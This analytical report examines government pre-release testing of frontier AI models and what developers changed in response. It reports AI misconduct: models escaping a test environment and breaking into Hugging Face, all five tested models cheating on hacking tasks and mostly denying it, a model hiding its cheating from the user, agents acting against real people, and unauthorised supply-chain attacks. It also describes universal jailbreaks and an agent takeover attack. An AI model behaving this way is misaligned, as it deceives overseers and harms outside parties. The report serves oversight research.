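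Staffing may be part of the reason. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about a third of UK AISI's technical staff, and the Commission's officials also have to enforce the AI Act. In July, two OpenAI models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to 高. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

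### China

Of these four systems, only China's normally requires official approval before launch. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for any service offered to the public that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes almost every chatbot open to the public in mainland China. The rules do not apply to internal research or to services that the mainland public cannot use.

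The filing works in this way:

1. The company assesses its service against an official standard, or hires a firm to do so.
2. It applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The application includes the assessment, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions, and the company gives officials accounts for trying the service.
3. Provincial officials check the documents and test the service. They can send the application back for changes.
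4. The national office reviews the application and, if it approves, adds the service to a public list.
5. The company opens the service and displays its filing number.

A company that builds an app on somebody else's approved model usually needs only a simpler provincial registration.

The standard shows what the regulator considers important. A technical committee issued it in February 2024 as TC260-003, and a national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The 2024 text lists 31 risks, which include content contrary to "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of privacy. It also sets numerical pass marks:

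| What the company checks | Minimum size | Pass mark in the 2024 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | A bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Harmless questions on sensitive subjects | A bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

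The last test stops a company from passing the others with a chatbot that refuses everything. A service can still pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. That may be tolerable for offensive or politically unwelcome content, where the harm depends partly on how often it appears, but it would be a poor standard for instructions to make a weapon, because a single correct answer could be enough.

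UK AISI and the American CAISI look for dangerous abilities that a model's safeguards may hide, whereas the Chinese filing assessment measures how a finished service behaves with its filters in place. A model with dangerous hacking skills could therefore pass the Chinese assessment if it refused the right questions, and a harmless model could fail it by giving politically unacceptable answers.

China's filing system gives its regulator a power over releases that UK AISI lacks. A company that fails the filing cannot lawfully open its service, and one that opens without approval risks an order to suspend it. The regulator had listed 346 approved services by the end of March 2025. It publishes the names of services and companies but not their scores, so outsiders cannot count the applications it refused or the changes it demanded. There is little public evidence of how much safer the system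 makes the services.

### Institutes in other countries

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries have set up organisations like Britain's, often with British help. They differ a good deal in form. Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside a government agency for information technology. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University. South Korea placed its institute in a state electronics laboratory in November 2024, the same month that Canada launched one. Canada's institute shares the abbreviation CAISI with the American centre but has no connection with it.

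France and India chose looser structures in early 2025. The French institute, INESIA, coordinates existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria. India planned a network of universities and other research partners around a central hub. Both countries can draw on specialists without hiring a large new staff, but a developer sharing an unreleased model would have to trust several organisations with it.

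Some of these institutes have dealt directly with developers. In October 2025, Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with the Japanese institute that covers evaluation methods. In April 2026, the Australian Government (2026) published a memorandum with Anthropic, in which the two parties express a shared intention to pursue the goals of Australia's National AI Plan, which include "keeping Australians safe".

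Australia made this agreement before its own institute was ready. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), which announced a separate agreement with Britain, described the institute as "currently being established" on 25 May. Under the agreement with Britain, the two countries aim to share information on new capabilities and risks and on good testing practice. This may be more useful to a new institute at first than access to a model, since the institute needs people and methods before it can do much with that access.

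Governments with established testers make similar agreements with each other. The United States and Britain agreed in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* to advance the partnership between CAISI and UK AISI. They planned to work on measurement and standards, improve their understanding of the most advanced models and exchange staff. The passage on the two institutes does not commit either to sharing an unreleased model with the other.

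### Joint tests by the international network

The institutes also test models together. Their international network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

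| Joint test | What the institutes tested | What they examined |
|---|---|---|
| First, late 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, performance in several languages, and invented facts in answers about a given text |
| Second, early 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages |
| Third, mid-2025 | AI agents | Leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity |

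In the second exercise, the institutes agreed on five subjects to test: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks. They translated a common set of prompts into languages that included Japanese, Korean, Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. Each team ran the prompts in its own language, and both a language model and human reviewers marked the answers. Comparing the two sets of marks showed where the automatic marking was unreliable. Safeguards were often somewhat weaker in other languages than in English, which a tester working only in English would have missed.

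The main purpose of the joint exercises was to improve the tests. If two institutes run the same questions on the same model and get different scores, the cause must be the set-up, the translation or the marking. Meta, Mistral and Google had already published the weights of the models used in the first two exercises, so every institute could use them without a confidentiality agreement, but the results could not affect the decision to release them.

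Testing an unreleased model is different because it needs the developer's consent and has to stay secret. The British and American institutes have tested some unreleased models together, but they relied on their own arrangements with developers. Membership of the network does not give an institute access to unreleased models, so a country that takes part in every joint test may still not see a new American model until its public release.

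### Why access depends on where the developer is based

A government can most easily compel companies on its own territory. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that most developers of the most advanced models are in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. Other governments can ask for access to the models or make it a condition of selling in their market.

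Britain has relied on asking developers for access to their models. This has worked well at times. The commentator tomsmilton wrote in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. But a developer's home government can interfere with such an arrangement. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and British access resumed only after 17 days. A British law requiring access might not have prevented this, because developers would have had strong reasons to obey their home government.

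A country that requires AI companies to give testers access to their models before selling them risks losing those companies from its market. Jonathan Reynolds, Britain's business secretary, rejected compulsory independent testing for this reason in December 2026. He argued that a British law could cut the country off from technology it needs, including for its own defence, Business Quarter reported. The day before, Metreweli had proposed that developers give independent researchers access to models before commercial release, and had compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. Her comparison is weaker for a country acting alone, since an AI company can skip one market and still serve the rest of the world. The government hopes to avoid the problem through an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which it plans to pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies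 in 2027.

The EU can be stricter because its market is much larger. The AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on that market, wherever the developer is based. But a developer could first offer a new model only to chosen customers in the United States, and the Commission would have much less leverage until the developer brought the model to the EU. A strict rule might then delay the European release without changing how the developer releases the model elsewhere.

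Many of the strongest Chinese models have published weights, so a foreign institute can download and examine them without anyone's consent. The UK's AI Security Institute has done this with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It found that their cyber abilities were similar to those of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. These measurements give the British government some warning of what attackers will soon be able to run on their own computers.

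## What the published test reports show

In late 2024, the American and British testing bodies each put their names to two reports, one on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one on OpenAI's o1, which they had jointly tested before release. The reports use the names US AISI and UK AISI because CAISI was then the US AI Safety Institute. Newer models surpassed both long ago, but the reports describe the testing in much more detail than the posts UK AISI has published since.

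### How the 2024 tests worked

The two institutes ran separate tests and compared methods and findings. They set the models written questions, had specialists watch the models at work and, in Claude's case, attacked the safeguards. They also ran the models as agents, in a loop:

1. The testers' software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything that has happened so far.
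2. The model proposes an action, such as a command to type.
3. The software runs the command on an isolated computer and adds the output to the record.
4. The loop starts again, until the model finishes the task or runs out of steps.

Most of the hacking tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text called the flag. For their main measure, the institutes counted a challenge as solved if the model found the flag in at least one of ten attempts. This rule is reasonable because a real attacker can also keep trying and can easily tell when an attempt has worked.

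Staff first ran trial versions on a separate set of tasks, read the results and corrected faults in the prompts and software. Otherwise a model might fail only because it typed a command in the wrong format, and the testers would mistake this for a lack of ability.

UK AISI also measured how much human help a model needed. If the model failed a challenge alone, a specialist might describe the weakness in the target system and see whether the model could exploit it. In another version, the specialist approved or corrected each step. A model that needs one hint could still be useful to a criminal who can supply it.

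### Results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers tests of biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. The institutes compared the model with its previous version and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* leaves out safeguards and adds the upgraded Claude to the comparison.

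The table gives the main scores, with the best score among the comparison models in brackets.

| Test | Tester | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | CAISI | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Hacking challenges for a technical non-expert | UK AISI | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| Hacking challenges for a cybersecurity apprentice | UK AISI | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
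| Improving machine-learning models | CAISI | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

The British hacking challenges came from a set of 47, including 32 that specialists had written privately. An "apprentice" on this scale has one to three years of professional experience.

In biology, CAISI tested Claude on the 1,166 questions in five categories of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical research. Using software for analysing DNA, Claude did slightly better than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. It roughly matched them at reading tables and did worse on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures. The o1 model performed about as well as the best comparison models.

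These questions cover ordinary laboratory skills rather than biological weapons, so a high score is only indirect evidence of danger. CAISI's staff suggested that uplift studies with people working in a laboratory would be better evidence. UK AISI also tested biological capabilities but withheld its findings both times.

The safeguard results were the most worrying. Publicly known jailbreaks got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most of CAISI's tests. UK AISI added jailbreaks of its own and could also routinely get past the safeguards. Earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other companies' models. The institutes noted that a company may have other measures against misuse.

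The most notable result for o1 was in hacking, where it solved 18 of CAISI's 40 challenges, including three cryptography problems that no other tested model had solved. Specialists from the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency helped assess its attempts. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

According to their technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested an early version of the model that had trouble using tools and formatting its output. Staff rewrote prompts and added ways for the model to recover from errors, but they thought a better-adjusted version might score higher. The early version also lacked some of the protections planned for the public one.

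### How much weight the scores can bear

Many of the differences in the table are too small to mean much. At apprentice level, Claude solved five of 14 challenges (36%) and the best comparison model solved four (29%). On CAISI's 40 challenges, Claude was one challenge behind.

The two reports also give different scores for the same model. The upgraded Claude scored 36% at apprentice level in the first report and 46% in the second, where it was the best of the comparison models. The institutes had tested a pre-release version the first time, and the number of apprentice challenges had since dropped from 14 to 13. Changes in the set-up may have contributed too. The o1 report also gives o1's own score at this level as 36% in the results and 46% in an overview. Tests this small could not reliably rank models of similar ability, though they could reveal a large jump.

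The scores may also be too low. Both institutes had access for "a limited period", and neither report gives the number of days. In the technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that users would probably find ways to get better performance from the model and bypass its safeguards more thoroughly. The institutes spent far less running the models than it would have cost to pay people to do the same tasks. UK AISI wrote that, in the time available, it could not estimate the upper limit of o1's abilities.

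Most of the British hacking challenges were at the two easiest levels. Only two required expert skills, and none required the skills of government hackers. A model that failed the expert challenges was probably not very dangerous in 2024, but the tests could not measure how dangerous a model might be if it passed them.

### What the institutes wrote about release

The institutes shared their first findings with both companies before release but published their reports afterwards. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude on 22 October 2024, and the report appeared four weeks later, on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the report followed on 18 December.

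The testers described their findings as preliminary and limited to a few subjects, and both technical reports warn readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release". That warning is consistent with the British institute's founding paper, which left release decisions to others. Because of it, Anthropic and OpenAI could not present the reports as government approval, and critics cannot cite them as evidence that the testers objected.

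### Claude Mythos Preview and later models

UK AISI's more recent publications are mostly short posts, each on one kind of risk. In November 2025, for example, it reported on tests for unwanted behaviour in three Claude models. It had received one of them, Opus 4.5, before release. Its most detailed results since then have been about hacking.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. UK AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* within two weeks. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

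A capture-the-flag challenge tests a few skills in isolation, while a real attack may require dozens of steps across several computers. The institute had therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

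Mythos Preview was the first model to finish this range, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It did not finish the second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came before the equipment, so the test provided little evidence about its ability to attack industrial machinery.

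The ranges are easier than most real targets. They have no staff defending the network, they lack common security tools, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

A month later, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. The April results were therefore already out of date, although the model's name had not changed.

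Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the model's abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reported their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of hacking tests. The British results partly support them. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview, but the newer version finished it twice as often. Neither result casts doubt on the finding that Mythos Preview was far ahead of the models tested before it.

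In the May post, the institute also estimates how quickly models' hacking ability is growing. It sorts its shorter challenges by how long a human expert would need, then works out the length of challenge that a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length models could complete was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

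The size of the difference is uncertain because the institute had only six challenges that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. It did this even though the institute limits how much text a model can process in these tests, which lowers scores. The shortage of hard challenges had mattered little in 2024, when models failed most challenges above the easiest level. By 2026 the shortage allowed the best models to reach the top of the scale, and the institute began building harder ranges with active defences.

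High scores can also be misleading if the model cheated. In July 2026, the institute tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Testers who only count solved tasks could mistake cheating for skill, so they also have to read the record of how a model reached its answer.

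Later that month, the institute had a serious incident of its own. Its testers had given models open internet access and switched off some of the developers' filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations outside the test, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute paused its most dangerous hacking tests and could not resume most of its evaluations until around the start of October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It may therefore not have run some of the hardest tests on new models that arrived in August or September.

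On 28 September, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports the newest finding from pre-deployment testing, that AI systems are losing some of the properties that let people monitor them.

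### The contrast with Chinese models

CAISI published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. It needed no agreement with DeepSeek because the models' weights are public. The reports came too late to affect the models' release, but they could influence whether American businesses used the models.

The first report was titled *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The titles of the 2024 joint reports name only the model and the kind of test, although the institutes had found they could routinely get past Claude's safeguards. CAISI depended on Anthropic and OpenAI for future access, while DeepSeek had given it no access to withdraw. This may explain the difference in the titles, but the Trump administration also wanted CAISI to examine Chinese models critically.

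### The pause on American reports

The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was one of the officials who told CAISI to pause its public reports, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Wall Street Journal story of 9 June 2026. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing results within the government.

The Journal's unnamed sources linked the pause to Executive Order 14409, which the administration was still putting into effect. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The sources also cited growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyber-attacks or develop biological weapons. The White House did not explain the pause publicly. A spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

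Security is a good reason to keep some details secret, because a report explaining how a model broke into a particular system could help attackers. But scores reveal much less than methods, and CAISI could have published scores without instructions for any of the attacks, as UK AISI had done for Mythos Preview two months earlier.

Senator Ted Budd objected to the pause in a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He accepted the need to protect critical infrastructure but asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and strengthen the American companies and organisations that build and test models. He also pointed to the DeepSeek reports, which had warned developers and businesses about security weaknesses in Chinese models.

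His argument is strongest for models like DeepSeek's, which attackers can already download and study, so secrecy mainly keeps information from potential customers. Publishing a report on an unreleased American model could expose a weakness before the developer has time to fix it. A short delay would prevent this, as it did in 2024, when the institutes published their reports only after release.

Six weeks after news of the pause, some of CAISI's work still reached the public through UK AISI, which published the two institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, around 23 July. They found it less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models. This was again a report on a foreign competitor, so it does not show whether CAISI could publish an unfavourable result about an American company.

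### From a test result to a release decision

The 2024 reports show that, before release, government testers had access to the models and the companies received some of the findings. Neither published summary mentions what the companies did in response.

Anthropic learned from the institutes before launch that jailbreaks often worked against Claude's safeguards. It might then have strengthened the safeguards, relied on other protections, or accepted the weakness because competing models had it too. The report doesn't show which it did, because the institutes tested a pre-release version and warned that an updated one might produce different results. Finding out would require Anthropic's own account or a repeat of the same attacks on the released model.

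The British institute published its results on Mythos Preview about two months before Anthropic released a public version with additional guardrails in June. But the institute did not publish the dates of its tests, so it is unclear whether the results reached Anthropic before it decided to limit the April release.

The published reports are useful as a record of what governments knew. By mid-April 2026, for example, British officials knew that an AI model could take over a small, undefended company network by itself. Readers can therefore judge later decisions by officials and developers against the information they had. But the record is incomplete because the institutes choose what to publish. UK AISI's unpublished biology results from 2024 might have been reassuring or alarming, and the lack of publication is not evidence of either.

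## What developers say they changed

The 2024 test reports leave out what OpenAI and Anthropic did with the findings. The companies' own accounts provide some of this information, and the changes they describe are repairs to safeguards. On 12 September 2025, each company published a post about its work with CAISI and UK AISI, and some later system cards describe what government testers found and how the company responded.

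### The posts of September 2025

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes a separate project with each government. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests in which both governments attacked the same filters.

| | OpenAI with CAISI | OpenAI with UK AISI | Anthropic with both |
|---|---|---|---|
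| Subject of the tests | Security of ChatGPT Agent | Safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Filters against jailbreaks on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 |
| Timing | Early access, then attacks on the released product | From May 2025 through the launches in July and August | Before and after launch |
| Problems reported | Two | More than a dozen | Five examples, no total |
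| Time to fix | One business day | Not given | Not given |

UK AISI worked with OpenAI for months. OpenAI provided unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and its internal rules on biological misuse. Testers could also read the reasoning of the monitors, separate models that check conversations for dangerous content. OpenAI turned off some protections so the testers could examine others one at a time, and it stopped its systems from banning their accounts.

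The testers looked mainly for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests. UK AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. Repeating the attack is better than testing once before launch, because the second attack shows whether the repair worked.

In response to the reports, OpenAI fixed faults in the product and in how it enforced its policies, and it further trained some of its classifiers, the smaller models that flag dangerous content. It also tested its improved monitoring against the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found. But OpenAI wrote only that "some" reports led to each kind of fix, so it is unclear how many led to no change.

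By the end, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI can ban accounts, so an ordinary attacker would probably lose access before finishing. Some of the weaknesses would also have been much harder to find without the inside information UK AISI had.

Anthropic gave the two governments several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks. The testers got models with protection ranging from none to full, documents on how the safeguards worked, a record of known weaknesses, and the classifiers' scores in real time. The teams were in touch daily during critical phases.

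Anthropic patched one group of weaknesses and improved its detection of others. One universal jailbreak led it to "fundamentally restructure" its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not others of the same type. This is the most demanding change in either post. Anthropic did not date the redesign, so it could have come before or after a particular model's launch. The company was still working on its response to another jailbreak when it published the post.

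The testers also questioned how much evidence Anthropic needed for its claims about risk, how it monitored models after launch and how quickly it could respond to problems. Such advice could affect a later release decision, but Anthropic gave no example.

Governments can also help build safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, the company worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for US nuclear weapons, on a classifier to detect nuclear misuse. Anthropic has used the classifier on real conversations with Claude. Government expertise clearly affected this safeguard, but through joint development rather than a finding from a pre-release test.

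### ChatGPT Agent, from report to fix

ChatGPT Agent carries out tasks on a computer for its user, including on websites where the user has logged in. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked. After the launch in July 2025, CAISI staff attacked the released product, partly with the help of ChatGPT Agent itself.

They found two new security flaws. At first they thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections would block any attempt to use them. They later developed an attack that got past those protections about half the time. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on other websites.

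CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Whether this counts as an effect of testing depends on which decision one has in mind:

| Condition for showing cause | Decision to launch | Decision to repair the product |
|---|---|---|
| Testers had access beforehand | Yes | Yes |
| Findings arrived in time | No, CAISI found the flaws after launch | Yes |
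| Something documented changed | No | Yes, OpenAI fixed both flaws |
| No other cause explains it as well | Does not apply | Probably met, since OpenAI called the flaws new and credited CAISI |

This is strong evidence that a government tester made a widely used product safer, but it is not evidence that the tester affected the decision to release it. Early access helped CAISI understand the system, though that understanding became useful only after the public was already using it.

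OpenAI did not publish when the flaws were reported or fixed, so users cannot tell how long they were open. Its post also does not mention whether CAISI repeated the attack after the fix. OpenAI deserves credit for responding quickly, though a company has strong reasons to fix a flaw like this in a live product immediately.

UK AISI's work on biological safeguards comes closer to showing an effect before release. The institute had access to prototypes from May, two months before the first launch, and the weekly meetings gave OpenAI time to make changes. OpenAI described the types of changes it made but did not say when it made them.

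Other causes are harder to rule out in this case. OpenAI ran three further campaigns to test its safeguards, which took more than 5,000 hours and may have found some of the same weaknesses. But OpenAI credited UK AISI with finding a group of faults in the product's configuration that let harmful material through unchecked. Government testing therefore probably improved the safeguards on at least one of the two products before launch.

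There is no sign that either launch depended on the results. OpenAI described the work as ongoing and deliberately not tied to any one launch. This let the testers continue after a release but also meant that no release had to wait for them.

### What the system cards report

A system card accompanies a particular model, so it can connect a test to a release more closely than a general post can. The table covers selected releases between November 2025 and September 2026. It omits Microsoft and several models from the other companies, so a model not listed may still have gone through government testing.

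| Date | Model | Government testing in the developer's account | Response in the developer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | Outside testing, but the safety results do not name the testers | No change credited to a named tester |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI took part in tests of biological risk | Anthropic based its release decision on the testing as a whole |
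| 23 April 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | CAISI and UK AISI tested abilities, and UK AISI got past the cyber safeguards | Several updates, but UK AISI could not check the final version |
| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | UK AISI got past the cyber safeguards in every round | OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak, then launched |
| 12 August 2026 | xAI's Grok 4.6 | Unnamed outside evaluators tested cyber abilities | No change credited to them |
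| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | The launch summary mentions outside jailbreak tests but no government tester | Repairs, but none credited to a named tester |

#### GPT-5.5

OpenAI gave both governments two versions of GPT-5.5, one close to the version it planned to launch and one that refused fewer requests. CAISI found no broad increase in biological abilities relevant to national security compared with a version of GPT-5 without refusals. Its cyber specialists saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI did not report changing anything in response, and results like these may not call for a change.

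UK AISI's findings on safeguards were more serious. In six hours of expert work, it developed a universal jailbreak that succeeded on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify the final version because the copy it received had a configuration fault.

The change is well documented and clearly follows the finding. However, OpenAI could have sent UK AISI a corrected copy and waited for the result before launching, and its card does not explain why it didn't. That check matters because a repair can fail or leave room for a similar attack. OpenAI did have evidence that the final safeguards blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks its private testers had found and verified, but those were other attacks.

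OpenAI also gave no dates for the tests by CAISI and UK AISI. It did give dates for SecureBio, a non-profit group that tested the model's abilities in biology from 2 to 9 April, two weeks before launch. If the government testers had a similar period, six hours was a small part of it, and there should have been time for a second attempt.

#### GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the most detailed account of government testing among these cards. UK AISI tested Sol, the largest model in the family, for hacking ability and signs that it would sabotage safety research. The institute also tested how easily people could monitor the model, and attacked the safeguards over several rounds.

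UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round. They often took only hours to develop and seemed to leave the model's hacking skills intact. The testers again had help that a real attacker would lack, including the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. By launch, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the jailbreaks UK AISI reported. UK AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

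OpenAI released the model anyway. It argued that every model probably has some universal jailbreaks, and that the aim is to make them take a lot of time and resources to find. It also said that causing serious harm takes many successful steps, so a second safeguard may stop an attacker who gets past the first, and that it can restrict or ban suspicious accounts. It added that wide access helps defenders, because the model was better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at exploiting them.

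These are reasonable arguments, but UK AISI's results weaken the first. A safeguard that experts can defeat within hours is not yet very hard to defeat, even if they had inside help. The jailbreaks also worked on long, multi-step tasks, which OpenAI considered the most dangerous kind in hacking.

Government testing therefore clearly changed GPT-5.6's safeguards, but it had no visible effect on whether OpenAI released the model. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group advised that the safeguards were sufficient for general release, and the company's leaders made the decision. OpenAI first limited the model to a small group of partners, but in its card for that preview it attributed the limit to a US government request and did not mention a test result.

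Work other than government testing may explain part of the improvement in safeguards. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for jailbreaks. The best attack it found succeeded 10% of the time at first and never after further fixes. Four private organisations also attacked the safeguards for more than a month. OpenAI reported that it had dealt with all their findings before launch, but it worded its statement about UK AISI's findings more cautiously.

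The behaviour tests also produced some worrying results. Sol tried to cheat in 12% of UK AISI's hacking tests, slightly less often than GPT-5.5. In other tests, Sol's private reasoning sometimes described its strategy as cheating, and its message to the user then played this down. OpenAI reported these findings without connecting them to any change in the model. They may have influenced later training, but the card gives no evidence of this.

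#### The other developers

The contents page of the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, which Anthropic published in February 2026, lists joint testing with CAISI on biology at "ASL-4", the safety level above the one under which Anthropic released the model. CAISI's work therefore seems to have contributed to the choice of safety level, which was important because a higher level would have required stronger precautions. In the summary, however, Anthropic wrote only that it had released the model "informed by the testing described here", which includes many of its own tests, so CAISI's influence on the decision cannot be separated from theirs.

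Some of Anthropic's later summaries rely heavily on comparisons between models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes overall about risk that the model did not exceed the abilities of the company's most capable one. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 makes a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5. If a company already accepts the risk of a stronger model, a new test of a weaker one is less likely to change its plans.

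Google has disclosed less about its outside testers. In April 2025, Fortune asked the company whether UK AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google did not answer, according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. Google published a model card a week later without mentioning outside tests, then added a reference to "third party external testers" on 28 April. Seven months later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Google still had not named the institutions that tested Gemini 3. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes plans to involve outsiders "where required or appropriate", which leaves the company wide discretion.

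xAI signed its agreement with CAISI in May 2026, after it had published its cards for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20. Grok 4.6 followed in August. In xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for that model, the company reported giving a version without restrictions to "third-party evaluators", who confirmed its own results on cyber abilities. It did not identify them. The acknowledgements thank 14 organisations, none of them a government body, but these are the partners that ran benchmarks and may not include the cyber evaluators. CAISI could have been one of the evaluators or could have had no part in the work.

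OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a programme of internal and external jailbreak testing for GPT-6 Astra, followed by repairs. OpenAI also checked that Astra could resist jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. The overview does not list those jailbreaks, but if they included the ones that UK AISI had found in GPT-5.6, AISI's test may have improved Astra even though it came too late to change the release of GPT-5.6.

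### How far the accounts can be trusted

Developers choose which findings to publish, and they have reasons to seem responsive. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for a single national system in which the federal government leads testing of the most advanced models and CAISI has a stronger role. Examples of successful work with CAISI support that proposal. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Anthropic was defending "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" in September 2026 while it considered going public.

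The larger problem is that a company can describe the weaknesses it fixed and leave out those it chose not to fix. Outsiders can't calculate what share of the government's findings led to a change, because neither the company nor the government publishes a full list.

Some of the disclosures are nevertheless believable because they are embarrassing. OpenAI gained little by reporting that UK AISI could not check GPT-5.5's final safeguards, or that UK AISI broke GPT-5.6's in every round. A company that only wanted to look responsive would probably have reported only the repairs. Inventing specific claims would also be risky, since the testers would know they were false.

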